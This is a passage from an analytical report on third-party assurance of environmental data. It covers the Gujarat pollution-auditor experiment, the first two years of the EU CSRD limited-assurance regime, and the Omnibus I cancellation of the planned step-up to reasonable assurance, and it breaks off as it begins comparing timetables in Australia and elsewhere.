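| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors also reported too few very clean plants. It looks as if many of them wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention. The reform reduced this habit, but 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in that band, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

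Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed system. This suggests that the reform did not work only by attracting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey of all the plants found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, and in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result because a few extremely dirty plants in the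 comparison group account for part of it. The estimated reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

The experiment supports the view that auditors should not take money from the companies they audit. People sometimes cite it as proof, but it tested four changes together, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which hints that this change had its own effect, although they did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-measurement. If nobody re-measured, an auditor could collect the higher fee without doing the work, or take a side payment from the plant.

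### Applying the result to judgements

Research funds covered the auditors' fees in Gujarat, which is only a temporary answer to Verra's question about who else would pay. A registry could presumably charge developers a levy and hire the auditors itself. Verra's other objection, that projects differ too much to fix a price in advance, is stronger. About nine in ten of the Gujarat plants were textile factories that needed the same tests, so a flat fee was easy to set. A forest in Brazil and a cookstove programme in Senegal would need quite different audits. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

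Re-measurement is a bigger obstacle. A second team could count the stoves in use, inspect the rice fields or measure the hectares cleared, and a registry could pay auditors according to how closely their figures matched the second team's. This would cover most of verification. For a baseline, the second team can only offer another opinion. If the auditor accepts a baseline of 1,000 hectares and the second team thinks 600 more likely, the registry learns that they disagree but not who is closer to the truth. Paying auditors to match the second team would reward them for guessing its opinion, which might well be the conventional one.

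Studies like those in the synthesis by Probst and colleagues partly address this problem. After several years, researchers can compare a protected forest with similar unprotected land to see whether the baseline was plausible. A registry could use the results to score the auditors who validated the projects, although the scores would arrive long after the credits had been sold. The method works best for many similar projects and is much weaker for a single wind farm, where the question is whether particular investors would have gone ahead without the credits.

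Random assignment and central payment don't require a second measurement, so a registry could adopt them for validation too. They would stop a developer from dropping a strict validator in favour of a lenient one. The experiment doesn't show how much more accurate validators' judgements would become, partly because it corrected a cruder fault. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented readings, which a return visit could expose. A validator may instead sincerely believe an optimistic forecast, and a return visit would find the same forecast and supporting documents.

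## The EU's limited-assurance mandate and its first two years

In 2022 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which requires large companies to publish a sustainability statement every year and have an independent firm check it. The firm must give limited assurance on the whole statement, which typically runs to more than 100 pages and covers emissions, wages, water, suppliers, bribery and whatever else matters at that company, including its plans. This is a much broader task than that of a carbon-market verifier, who checks a tonnage.

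The first companies to report, for the 2024 financial year, were mostly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. An older directive already required them to publish some non-financial information. Other large companies and then smaller listed ones were due to follow, but Omnibus I, a later directive, postponed those stages and then cancelled most of them. The results so far therefore come mainly from large companies with some experience of non-financial reporting.

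### What the law requires assurers to check

Nancy Kamp-Roelands, in *The CSRD*, a study of assurance at Dutch listed companies, quotes the article that sets the assurer's task. The assurer has to give a conclusion on:

- whether the statement complies with the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), the EU's rules on what companies disclose and how
- the process by which the company decided what to report
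- whether the company has tagged the statement digitally, so that software can read it
- the company's disclosures under the EU Taxonomy, a classification of environmentally sustainable activities, such as the share of turnover that comes from them

Tagging hasn't mattered much yet. *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026), a survey of 196 companies' statements by the audit firm EY, still treats it as something to prepare for.

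The ESRS consist of general disclosures and ten topical standards: five on the environment, four on people and one on business conduct. Together they list about 1,200 items of information. A company reports fully on a topic only if it judges the topic material. Under the *double materiality* test, a topic is material if the company significantly affects people or the environment in that area, or if the topic significantly affects the company's finances.

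Suppose the cement maker described earlier takes water from a river that farmers downstream also need. It pays almost nothing for the water and nobody is threatening its permit, so an investor might not care. Under double materiality, the harm to the farmers is enough to require the company to report on water.

Companies apply the test in a *double materiality assessment*. They list their possible impacts, risks and opportunities, consult employees, customers and others, score each item and set a threshold. EY counted between 9 and 124 material impacts, risks and opportunities per company, averaging about 37. EFRAG (2026), the body that drafts the ESRS, examined 905 assured statements and found that companies judged an average of 6.4 of the ten topics to be material.

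If the cement maker wrongly decides that water is immaterial, it publishes no water figures, and an assurer who checked only the published figures would find nothing wrong. The assurer must therefore also check how the company decides what is material, which is meant to catch such errors. Dutch assurers interpreted this requirement differently. Some concluded that the process complied with the ESRS, but others concluded only that it matched the company's own description. A company with a poor process could pass the second test by describing it accurately.

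### Who does the checking

By default, the company's financial auditor provides the assurance. A country may also allow other audit firms, independent providers that are not audit firms, or both. EY lists six countries that have put the CSRD into national law and allowed independent providers: Denmark, Estonia, France, Greece, Lithuania and Norway.

So far the option has hardly mattered. In EY's sample, financial auditors signed every assurance report except one in France. Audit firms also produced all 63 of the Dutch reports for 2024, although the year before, two of the largest companies had used Lloyd's Register and DNV, which have an environmental or quality-control background. The Dutch government preferred auditors because they already have systems for quality control and ethics that other providers could not quickly copy. The carbon market, by contrast, requires technical experience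 in the client's industry. Audit firms try to make up for lacking that experience by adding sustainability specialists to their teams.

*ESRS sustainability statements*, by the accountancy federation Accountancy Europe, estimates that 52 of the largest listed EU companies paid an average of 19% of their financial audit fee for sustainability assurance. The figure ranged from 2% to 76%.

A fee of 2% is hard to interpret because CSRD assurers don't yet agree on how much work a proper engagement involves. The assurer may have done only a superficial check, or may have reused a lot of evidence from a very large financial audit. In Gujarat, the researchers could see that fees were too low because they knew what a proper pollution audit cost.

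### Starting without a standard

The duty began before the EU had its own assurance standard. The CSRD gave the European Commission until October 2026 to adopt one, and the Omnibus has moved the deadline to July 2027. In the meantime, countries can use national standards, but not all countries have one. The Commission therefore asked the Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies, which brings together national audit supervisors, for guidelines to keep practice reasonably consistent.

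The CEAOB adopted the guidelines on 30 September 2024, three months before the first reporting year ended (CEAOB, 2024). They are not binding, but national authorities may recommend or require them, according to *CEAOB*, a notice from ECIIA, the European internal auditors' confederation. In Accountancy Europe's sample, two-thirds of assurers followed ISAE 3000 and the rest a national standard.

The guidelines suggested that assurers giving a clean conclusion state that nothing had led them to believe the information was "not fairly presented" in accordance with the ESRS. Kamp-Roelands found that none of the Dutch assurers used this wording. In 57 of the 63 reports, they referred instead to whether the company had prepared the statement in accordance with the rules. This claim is narrower, because a statement can follow every rule and still give a misleading overall impression, especially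 if the rules leave a lot open. She suggests that companies and auditors may have seen "fair presentation" as a greater litigation risk.

Some foreign assurers went further and restricted who could rely on their work. KPMG's report on Unilever states that anyone other than the company relies on it at their own risk. This is odd for a service meant to give confidence to people outside the company.

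### Results for 2024

Kamp-Roelands looked at all 75 companies in the three main Amsterdam share indices, so her results don't depend on which companies published early. She also compared 2024 with the last year before the CSRD.

| Dutch listed companies | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with sustainability assurance | 45 | 63 |
| Assurance on selected indicators only | 15 | 4 |
| Assurer checked against the company's own criteria only | 16 | 3 |
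| Reasonable assurance only | 3 | 0 |
| A mix of reasonable and limited assurance | 5 | 4 |
| Qualified conclusions | 2 | 0 |
| Reports with an emphasis of matter | 2 | 59 |
| Reports describing the matters that needed most attention | 8 | 1 |

The CSRD widened what assurers looked at. Shell's 2023 assurance, for instance, had covered only its carbon dioxide figures. Companies also stopped choosing their own criteria, which makes reports easier to compare.

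But the level of assurance fell. All three companies that had bought only reasonable assurance in 2023 moved to a mix or to limited assurance, and those with a mix often reduced the part under reasonable assurance. Companies had far more material to get assured in 2024, which may fully explain the drop. The legal minimum may also have become the normal choice.

KPMG issued both of the qualified conclusions in 2023. One concerned DSM-Firmenich's *Scope 3* emissions, which arise at a company's suppliers and customers. KPMG could not fully reconcile the spending data behind the emissions estimate with the company's accounts after a merger. The other concerned emissions connected with ASR Nederland's insurance business.

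At the 2023 rate, we would expect about three qualified conclusions among the 63 reports for 2024. There was good reason to expect more, because more than half of the companies covered by the older directive had no assurance in 2023 or had assurance on only a few indicators. Many were therefore having a full check for the first time, against new rules, and they all passed.

Assurers added emphasis-of-matter paragraphs to 94% of the reports instead of qualifying their conclusions. In 54 of the 59 cases, the paragraph concerned the materiality assessment, the inherent limits of the data, or both, usually in standard wording. The Dutch accountants' institute had published a template, and the European Contact Group, which represents six large audit networks, had circulated wording about first-year reporting in October 2024.

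Accountancy Europe's *CSRD Practice Forum Meeting* (2025) reports that participants at an industry forum described these paragraphs as "not hidden qualifications". This is formally correct, but a warning that appears on nearly every report doesn't help a reader identify which company has the least reliable data.

Other first-year samples show similar results. Accountancy Europe found no qualified conclusions among its 52 companies, and half of the assurance reports contained an emphasis of matter or a similar paragraph. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* (2025) mentions "a very small number" of qualified conclusions. These samples probably overlap, and they come from firms that sell assurance or from a body that represents accountants.

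Accountancy Europe also lists the grounds for the few qualified conclusions that it found outside its sample:

- inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent disclosures about Scope 3 emissions
- failure to report metrics that the standard on resource use and the circular economy requires
- reliance on unverified data from third parties
- incomplete Taxonomy disclosures

In each case the company had left out something the rules require, or had a problem with the data or method behind a figure. None of the grounds was a disagreement about which topics are material or whether a target or plan is sound.

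### Results for 2025

By the end of March 2026, 196 of the companies in EY's first-year sample had published a second statement. All but three had obtained assurance, and only one received a qualified conclusion. About nine in ten had limited assurance on the entire statement. Another 9% added reasonable assurance on selected figures, slightly fewer than the year before, and one German financial company obtained reasonable assurance on everything.

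The mandate probably doesn't explain all of this, because 94 of the 196 companies had no legal duty to publish. They were in countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, that had not yet put the CSRD into national law. The three companies without assurance had all bought it the previous year, and all came from countries where it was optional. EFRAG's larger dataset grew from 656 assured statements to 905, but only 554 companies appear in both years. Some companies in countries without the law had stopped publishing assured statements, though others may have missed EFRAG's April cut-off date.

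Accountancy Europe's *CSRD Practice Forum Meeting* (2026) summarises a survey of assurance teams at the six large networks. The teams found the second year smoother and the companies better prepared, but still considered most companies' sustainability controls weaker than their financial controls. They had persistent trouble with Scope 3 emissions, some social metrics and the Taxonomy, and consistently found forward-looking and qualitative disclosures hard to assure. These are the assurers' own impressions, so they are more useful as a list of problems than as evidence of how well anyone dealt with them.

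Supervisors were still mostly working through the first year's statements. The same account of the forum reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, called for proportionate enforcement in July 2025. In October it published a fact-finding exercise in which it described companies' efforts as encouraging but asked for less boilerplate, more company-specific judgement and clearer materiality disclosures. ESMA was looking at the companies' reporting rather than the assurers' work, but a statement can evidently contain a lot of boilerplate and still get a clean conclusion.

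### Why almost every conclusion was clean

The most favourable explanation is that assurers found errors and companies corrected them before publication, so the assurers could issue clean reports.

AFM's *CSRD assurance* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets authority, questioned the six firms licensed to audit listed companies, banks and insurers, and looked at ten CSRD engagements. It saw cases where the assurers' work led companies to improve their materiality assessments, add missing greenhouse gas emissions or apply the ESRS correctly. Some assurance teams started examining the materiality process as early as 2023. They often reviewed first drafts in the second half of 2024, which left time for changes. The AFM gives examples but no count of these cases, and we don't know how many errors the teams missed.

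A less favourable explanation is that the checks were too light. The teams told the AFM that they struggled to decide how much checking limited assurance required. When companies estimated emissions, some teams only confirmed that the emission factors matched the company's source, while others also compared them with alternative sources. The simpler check would catch a copying error but not a badly chosen factor.

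The AFM views the firms' efforts positively, but it did not assess whether they had gathered enough evidence or reached the right conclusions, and it did not examine all the files in full. We may learn more from other supervisors' reviews. BAOB's *Action Plan 2026* (2026) includes reviews of Belgian auditors' limited-assurance reports.

In EY's second-year sample, 83 of 196 companies (42%) corrected errors from an earlier period, even though all 196 had obtained assurance in the first year. EY reasonably treats the corrections as a sign that data quality is improving, and the second year's assurance may have brought some of the errors to light. Many were presumably too small to affect anyone's decisions. But if even one in ten of the 83 companies had corrected a material error, about eight of the original statements (4% of the sample) would have been materially wrong, whereas other first-year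 samples contained hardly any qualified conclusions.

The third possibility is that the ESRS are too loose for companies to breach. The AFM notes that they give companies considerable latitude in making estimates. Two companies with the same suppliers could use different methods, report quite different Scope 3 emissions and both comply. The ESRS also let companies omit some difficult disclosures in the early years. In EY's sample, 132 of the 196 companies used this option to leave out the expected financial effects of climate change, so their assurers had no such estimates to check.

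If an assurer can show only that a figure is very uncertain, not that it is wrong, the company can describe the uncertainty and the assurer can refer readers to the description. Kamp-Roelands suspects that assurers asked their clients to add such descriptions, which would explain why qualified conclusions disappeared while emphasis-of-matter paragraphs multiplied. She also asks how large an uncertainty could become before an assurer would have to qualify the conclusion. Carbon-market verifiers at least have a percentage to start from when making that judgment.

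Loose criteria can't explain everything, though, because some of the requirements are fairly definite. EY found that 12% of companies did not describe their value chain anywhere. It also found that the 166 companies claiming to have a climate transition plan did not always cover what the ESRS require, such as how their targets fit the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Yet only one company received a qualified conclusion. Transitional reliefs might excuse some of these gaps, and assurers might have judged others immaterial, but readers can't tell which from a standard clean conclusion.

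The start-up period may also have kept the numbers down. EY, PwC and Accountancy Europe looked at companies that had published by the end of March, so they missed late publishers, which might have had more trouble with their assurers. Where the law was not yet in force, a company that expected a bad conclusion could go without assurance. Five of the Dutch companies within the CSRD's scope had no assurance for 2024, for reasons that included financial problems and the lack of a law in force. The AFM had accepted that large companies and their auditors would need time to adjust to the new rules, and Kamp-Roelands thinks this may have influenced auditors.

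My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it picked one explanation for the entire statement.

Corrections before publication probably explain much of the record for measured quantities, such as fuel use or staff numbers, where an assurer can point to the right figure. For Scope 3 emissions, it is hard to tell light checks from loose criteria, because a wide range of estimates may be acceptable. The AFM saw assurers get companies to change their materiality assessments, but these assessments don't appear among the published grounds for qualification.

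Rechecking a random sample of assured statements would show how many factual errors the assurers had missed, but not whether a company had set its materiality threshold at the right level.

### How limited assurance looks to companies and readers

Some companies at the 2026 forum complained that limited assurance can feel close to reasonable assurance. Assurers had asked for extensive documentation of assumptions, particularly where estimates were uncertain or data immature, and sometimes for evidence on data points that few users would care about. The assurers replied that they can't give a conclusion without evidence, and that better internal controls would let them do less work in low-risk areas.

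Both sides may be right, as the assurance risk formula shows. Suppose, for illustration, that assurers aim for an overall risk of 15% in a limited engagement and 5% in a reasonable one. Company A has weak controls, so there is a 60% chance that a material error reaches the assurer. The chance is 20% at Company B.

**limited assurance at Company A: detection risk = 15% ÷ 60% = 25%**

**reasonable assurance at Company B: detection risk = 5% ÷ 20% = 25%**

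Both assurers can accept missing a quarter of the errors, so they may have to do a similar amount of checking. Company A pays for work that feels like reasonable assurance but gets the weaker wording. That wording is still right, because the remaining risk for a reader of Company A's statement is three times as high.

The AFM's review fits this account. In the ten engagements, the AFM saw no team relying on the client's internal controls, partly because the controls were immature. Many companies also lacked assured figures from earlier years, so teams could make little use of comparisons over time, normally a low-effort way to do limited assurance. The teams instead took samples, recalculated figures and traced them to source documents. Some of this extra work should disappear as companies build up a history of assured data.

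It is less clear whether readers understand the difference between the two levels. Kamp-Roelands cites research, including experiments by Cheng, Green and Ko (2014) and by Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk (2017), showing that assurance improves how investors evaluate sustainability information. But an investor who prefers an assured report to an unassured one might still mistake a limited-assurance conclusion for a full audit opinion. To test this, researchers would have to give similar investors the same statement with different levels of assurance and compare how much they relied on it.

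Readers have at least some reason to care about the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Kamp-Roelands also cites Braam, Habermann and Drissen (2025), who found that companies with reasonable assurance have a smaller gap between what they report and how they perform. The extra checking may not be the cause, since companies with little to hide may be more willing to buy reasonable assurance. According to the recap of the 2025 forum, which companies, assurers, regulators and users of the statements attended, the two concepts "continue to confuse".

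Investors may not yet be reading the statements closely enough for the distinction to matter. Several companies at the 2026 forum said they had received little or no feedback from investors or analysts, and participants thought credit rating agencies were still requesting data for their own models with limited regard for what the companies had judged material.

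## The planned move to reasonable assurance and its removal by the Omnibus

The EU intended limited assurance as a starting point. Under the 2022 directive, the European Commission had to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. It then had to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies and, if it was, adopt standards for that level by 1 October 2028. Omnibus I cancelled the second step in March 2026.

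### Why the EU started with limited assurance

Recital 60 of the CSRD, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain their reasons for a law, sets the goal of a similar level of assurance for sustainability reports and financial accounts. It also explains why the directive didn't require this at once. Assurers had no agreed standard, so they might have had quite different ideas of what reasonable assurance involved, especially for forecasts and qualitative disclosures. Companies and assurers needed time to develop their methods. Reasonable assurance also costs more, and a gradual start would spread the increase.

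The legislators expected a reasonable-assurance opinion on forward-looking information to confirm only that the company had prepared it in accordance with the applicable standards. If the cement maker had promised to halve its emissions by 2035, the assurer would have checked thoroughly whether the company had presented the target as the ESRS require, but would not have given an opinion on whether the company would meet it. Reasonable assurance would probably have made the most difference to measured quantities, such as last year's emissions.

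Companies had no fixed date for moving to reasonable assurance. They would have had to move only after the Commission adopted the standards. According to *Omnibus I*, a law firm's comparison of the competing drafts, the Commission also had to specify when the standards applied. If the Commission had found reasonable assurance infeasible, limited assurance would have continued. In the meantime, any company could choose to buy reasonable assurance and count as having complied.

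### From proposal to law

By 2025 the Commission had set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. It was responding partly to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which called the sustainability reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden".

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 26 February 2025, when the first companies were starting to publish their statements for 2024. According to the proposal's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)81* (2025), the Commission wanted to end the planned move to reasonable assurance and restrict the CSRD to large companies with more than 1,000 employees. It also wanted to drop the deadline for limited-assurance standards and issue guidelines by 2026 instead.

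A separate "stop-the-clock" directive came into force in April 2025. It gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years to start, so that they would not have to prepare for a duty the EU was about to remove.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed to drop the planned move to reasonable assurance and narrowed the scope further by adding a turnover threshold. Parliament and the Council reached their final agreement on 9 December 2025, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). The directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to put it into national law (European Parliament, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, 2026).

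### What recitals 3 to 6 changed

Recital 5 of *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deals with reasonable assurance in two sentences. One describes the old deadline and the feasibility assessment. In the other, the legislators remove the requirement to adopt standards "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance". The wording is almost identical to that of the Commission's proposal from a year earlier. The legislators gave no reason other than cost, such as poor data or assurers being unable to do the work.

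The European Parliament and Council changed the Commission's plan for limited assurance more. In Recital 4, they mention companies' complaints about assurers' work and ask the Commission to consider them when it writes the standards. But they also thought the lack of a common standard was contributing to these problems, so they restored a deadline of 1 July 2027 for the standards. By then, companies in the first group may have had their statements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 assured without an EU standard.

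Recital 3 makes it easier for firms to enter the sustainability assurance market. A firm that audits financial statements must normally have qualified auditors or other audit firms holding most of its voting rights and most seats on its management body. A firm that assures sustainability reports now needs only one responsible partner who is an approved statutory auditor. The legislators considered the old conditions disproportionate now that fewer companies have to report. The change might help firms owned mainly by engineers or environmental specialists, although they would still need an auditor to take responsibility for the work.

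Recital 6 covers auditors from outside the EU who assure the reports of non-EU companies listed there. For financial years starting between 2025 and 2030, these auditors are exempt from EU oversight. A national authority must register them if they provide certain information, including:

- the standards and independence rules that they followed
- a declaration about the signing auditor's knowledge of sustainability assurance
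- a description of the firm's quality controls
- whether and when anyone last reviewed the quality of its sustainability assurance

An auditor whose sustainability work nobody has reviewed can apparently register by disclosing that fact. The legislators justify this by saying that full registration would be disproportionate in the first years and that oversight depends on the EU first recognising other countries' systems as equivalent or adequate. Until 2030, investors may therefore see assurance reports on two companies listed on the same exchange even though EU authorities supervise only one of the assurers.

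### How many companies left

The legislators also raised the size thresholds well above those in the original law.

| | CSRD, 2022 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Omnibus I, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU companies | At least two of: over 250 employees, turnover over €50 million, balance sheet over €25 million | Over 1,000 employees, plus turnover over €50 million or balance sheet over €25 million | Over 1,000 employees and turnover over €450 million |
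| Listed small and medium-sized companies | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Non-EU groups, by turnover in the EU | Over €150 million | Over €450 million | Over €450 million |

Non-EU groups also need a subsidiary or branch in the EU above a certain size, which the Omnibus raised to €200 million in turnover.

The best available estimate of the effect comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal. The number of companies that would have had to report under the original law depends heavily on how many subsidiaries would rely on their parent's report instead of publishing their own. It ranges from about 31,000 if all eligible subsidiaries did so to about 77,000 if none did. The Commission assumed that 30% of subsidiaries would publish their own reports, which gave about 45,000.

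The 1,000-employee threshold removes about 35,000 of the original 45,000 companies. The Commission estimated that another 3,000 had more than 1,000 employees but no more than €450 million in turnover, so the final thresholds remove about 38,000 in total, or 84%. About 7,000 remain, perhaps nearer 6,500 before rounding. All of these figures come from a commercial database that does not match the legal definitions exactly.

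Most of the 38,000 companies had never published a CSRD statement, because their first reporting year had not arrived. Companies in the first group to report that fall below the new thresholds can stop reporting from the 2027 financial year, and EU countries may exempt them for 2025 and 2026.

### The case for removing the step-up

The main argument is cost. The European Commission assumed that the companies its proposal exempted would each pay an average of €56,350 a year for limited assurance, compared with €33,640 for preparing the report. Exempting 35,000 companies would therefore save about €2 billion a year in assurance fees.

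The Commission published no such estimate for removing the step-up, but its other assumptions allow a rough one. It put the annual cost of limited assurance at €120,000 for the larger companies that would stay in scope. If reasonable assurance costs half as much again, 7,000 companies would together pay an extra €420 million a year. If it costs twice as much, the extra would be €840 million. Both multipliers are invented, and the average fee could be higher now that the smaller of those companies have also left the scope. Still, the saving is probably well below the €2 billion from reducing the scope. It is substantial, but legislators could have weighed it against the benefits if they had asked for an estimate.

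Businesses also told the Commission that the market was not ready. They said limited assurance was already costly and complex because assurers had less skill with sustainability data than with accounts. They added that uncertainty about the assurer's role was leading companies to do more than the law required. Some wanted to keep limited assurance and remove the possibility of moving to reasonable assurance, which is what the Commission chose. Others wanted to delay reasonable assurance by three years or abolish compulsory assurance. The Commission did not explain why a delay would not have been enough.

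The first two years of reports support the businesses' argument that it was too early for reasonable assurance. The Dutch authority found immature controls, and assurers had trouble with supply-chain emissions and qualitative disclosures. Legislators had treated similar problems as reasons to start with limited assurance in 2022, and the problems remained in 2025.

Another argument is that few investors seem to use the reports, so stricter checking would benefit few people. Some companies did report little or no feedback from investors, but that was after only two years of CSRD statements. Investors might also pay more attention to figures that had been checked more strictly, so we can't tell from this evidence whether stricter checking would benefit many people or few.

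### The case against removing it

The clearest loss from dropping the move to reasonable assurance is in the reliability of companies' reports. Companies with reasonable assurance tend to show a smaller gap between what they report and how they perform, although this may be because they are more careful. The change affects reports from the largest companies, which the European Parliament and Council themselves describe in recital 7 as having the greatest environmental and social impacts.

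Companies also have less reason to improve their internal controls. Speeki, which sells services in this field and so benefits from demand for them, says the profession had been advising companies to obtain limited assurance, build controls and then move to reasonable assurance when the law required it. The Omnibus removed the legal reason for that last step.

Companies with good controls still benefit to some extent under limited assurance. In the earlier example, an assurer aiming for an overall risk of 15% could accept missing only a quarter of the errors at a company with weak controls. If better controls leave a 20% chance that a material error reaches the assurer, the assurer can accept missing three-quarters (15% ÷ 20%) and do much less checking. But the company benefits only if the assurer relies on its controls, and an assurer giving limited assurance often doesn't test them. Reasonable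 assurance would have required the assurer at least to examine how the controls were designed and whether they existed.

Companies that prepared early for reasonable assurance may have wasted some of the money they spent, but probably not all of it, because better records are useful even to a company that never pays for it. The European Commission heard at a meeting in February 2025 that early movers should not be put at a disadvantage, although this concerned the sustainability rules generally.

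Campaigners opposed the Omnibus mostly for reasons broader than the assurance level. The Veblen Institute, a French think tank, argued in *Omnibus package* (2025) that the CSRD was meant to bring sustainability into the work of accounting teams and managers. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, reported warnings from NGOs that the Omnibus would undo years of progress on corporate accountability. These concerns apply to the assurance level too, but for campaigners, a company leaving the regime is a much bigger loss than one staying at limited assurance.

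### Did anyone assess whether it was feasible?

The European Commission probably had not completed its assessment of whether reasonable assurance was feasible when it proposed dropping the planned move to it in February 2025. Its explanation for the proposal mentioned costs and predictability but gave no finding on feasibility, and recital 5 of the final directive mentions the assessment only as part of the old law. The assessment was not due until 2028, and the Commission would have had little evidence to use in early 2025 because companies had barely started publishing assured statements.

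That explains why the assessment did not exist yet, but it is also a reason to wait. The EU could have left the condition in place and decided after observing a few years of limited assurance. But companies would have faced several more years of uncertainty about their costs, which the Commission wanted to avoid.

The Commission didn't carry out a general impact assessment of the Omnibus either. Under an agreement between the EU institutions, it is supposed to do one for proposals it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, a senior official effectively decided that no impact assessment was needed by instructing departments to prepare a staff working document instead. The Commission argued that the matter was urgent and that this document set out the supporting evidence and cost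 estimates.

The European Commission held no public consultation on the Omnibus proposal and relied on earlier exchanges. One was a call for evidence in late 2023, before any company had published a sustainability statement under the CSRD. Business associations and companies sent 119 of the 193 responses. The European Ombudsman questioned how far the earlier exchanges covered the contents of the Omnibus, and noted that mainly industry and business interests had attended two meetings in February 2025.

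On 27 November 2025, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration by the Commission. MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025) reports that the Commission had not justified the urgency and had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. Parliament and the Council reached their agreement twelve days later. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that the Commission did not reply to the finding until February 2026. The legislators adopted the directive that same month.

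The finding concerns how the Commission prepared the law. A proper assessment might well have supported the removal, given what assurers have since said about controls and data. But nobody compared the cost of reasonable assurance with its benefits for the 7,000 companies that would have needed it.

### Why the step-up failed

The number of companies in scope does not seem to have been the main obstacle to reasonable assurance, since the legislators could have kept the step-up for the smaller group that remained after the Omnibus. Requiring it of 45,000 companies, many with only a few hundred employees, would understandably have provoked opposition, and assurers would have had to find the staff to check them all. But the Omnibus removed most of these companies, and in recital 7 the European Parliament and Council describe the rest as "the most able to absorb the costs" of reporting.

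The breadth of the reports may have mattered more. The planned opinion covered the entire sustainability statement, from fuel use to the materiality assessment, so the EU could not require reasonable assurance for emissions without requiring it for everything else. Some businesses had asked for assurance requirements suited to the data. A law requiring reasonable assurance only for selected figures would have cost less and left out the disclosures that are hardest to assure.

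The step-up to reasonable assurance depended on a later decision. In 2025, nobody had a legal duty to obtain it, and its supporters had no positive feasibility finding to cite. The condition also meant that companies could not predict whether they would have to pay for a higher level of assurance, which gave opponents an argument. The Commission cited greater predictability as a benefit of ending the step-up.

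Firm dates didn't protect other parts of the CSRD, however.

| Part of the plan | Timing before the Omnibus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First reports from other large companies | For 2025 | Postponed to 2027, then cancelled for most |
| First reports from listed small and medium-sized companies | For 2026, with an optional two-year delay | Cancelled |
| Reporting standards for particular industries | First set by June 2026 | Cancelled |
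| Limited-assurance standards | October 2026 | Postponed to July 2027 |
| Reasonable-assurance standards | October 2028, if feasible | Cancelled |

Only the measure in the last row depended on a feasibility assessment. The legislators cancelled or postponed the others too, so setting a fixed date for reasonable assurance would probably not have prevented its removal. A rule was more likely to survive if companies were already following it, although this was no guarantee. Limited assurance survived for the largest companies despite calls to abolish it, but smaller companies in the first group were exempted after they had begun reporting.

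**The politics of competitiveness would probably have defeated any design.** The Omnibus also cut back the EU's due diligence directive, which requires companies to address harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains. That law had no planned increase in assurance, yet legislators raised its thresholds from 1,000 to 5,000 employees and from €450 million to €1.5 billion in turnover, and removed its requirement for climate transition plans. That two quite different laws were cut back in similar ways suggests that the campaign to reduce burdens mattered more than the details of either.

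This is the most convincing of the three explanations, but "any design" is too strong. Parliament and the Council kept compulsory assurance and insisted on a deadline for the limited assurance standard when the Commission wanted no deadline. They were evidently willing to keep requirements they thought useful or that might reduce confusion. They might have accepted reasonable assurance on a few measured quantities, particularly plant emissions that carbon-market verifiers already check at that level. This would have added little cost for companies whose emissions are already checked, but readers would have learned nothing new about the judgements and plans in the rest of the report.

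The European accountancy federation expects assurance to stay at the limited level for the foreseeable future. By 30 April 2031, the Commission must review how well the directive is working and whether to widen its scope again. Because the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt reasonable-assurance standards, returning to the original plan would need new legislation.

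## Step-up timetables in Australia, California and the SEC climate rule

Australia, California and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, all planned to start with limited assurance and require reasonable assurance later. Unlike the EU, they wrote the date of the second step into law at the outset. Their schemes are also much narrower than the CSRD. Australia's covers only climate, and the two American schemes require assurance only for greenhouse gas emissions.

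All three divide emissions into *scopes*, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a cement maker's kiln. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3, which CSRD assurers struggled with, covers emissions from suppliers and customers.

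### Australia

Australia's Corporations Act requires large companies to publish a climate report alongside their annual accounts. For financial years starting on or after 1 July 2030, the company's auditor must give reasonable assurance on the whole report. The Act leaves the assurance requirements for earlier years to the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), which set them out in ASSA 5010, *Timeline for Audits and Reviews of Information in Sustainability Reports* (2025).

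Companies join in three groups, largest first, for financial years starting from January 2025, July 2026 and July 2027. Each group goes through the same steps.

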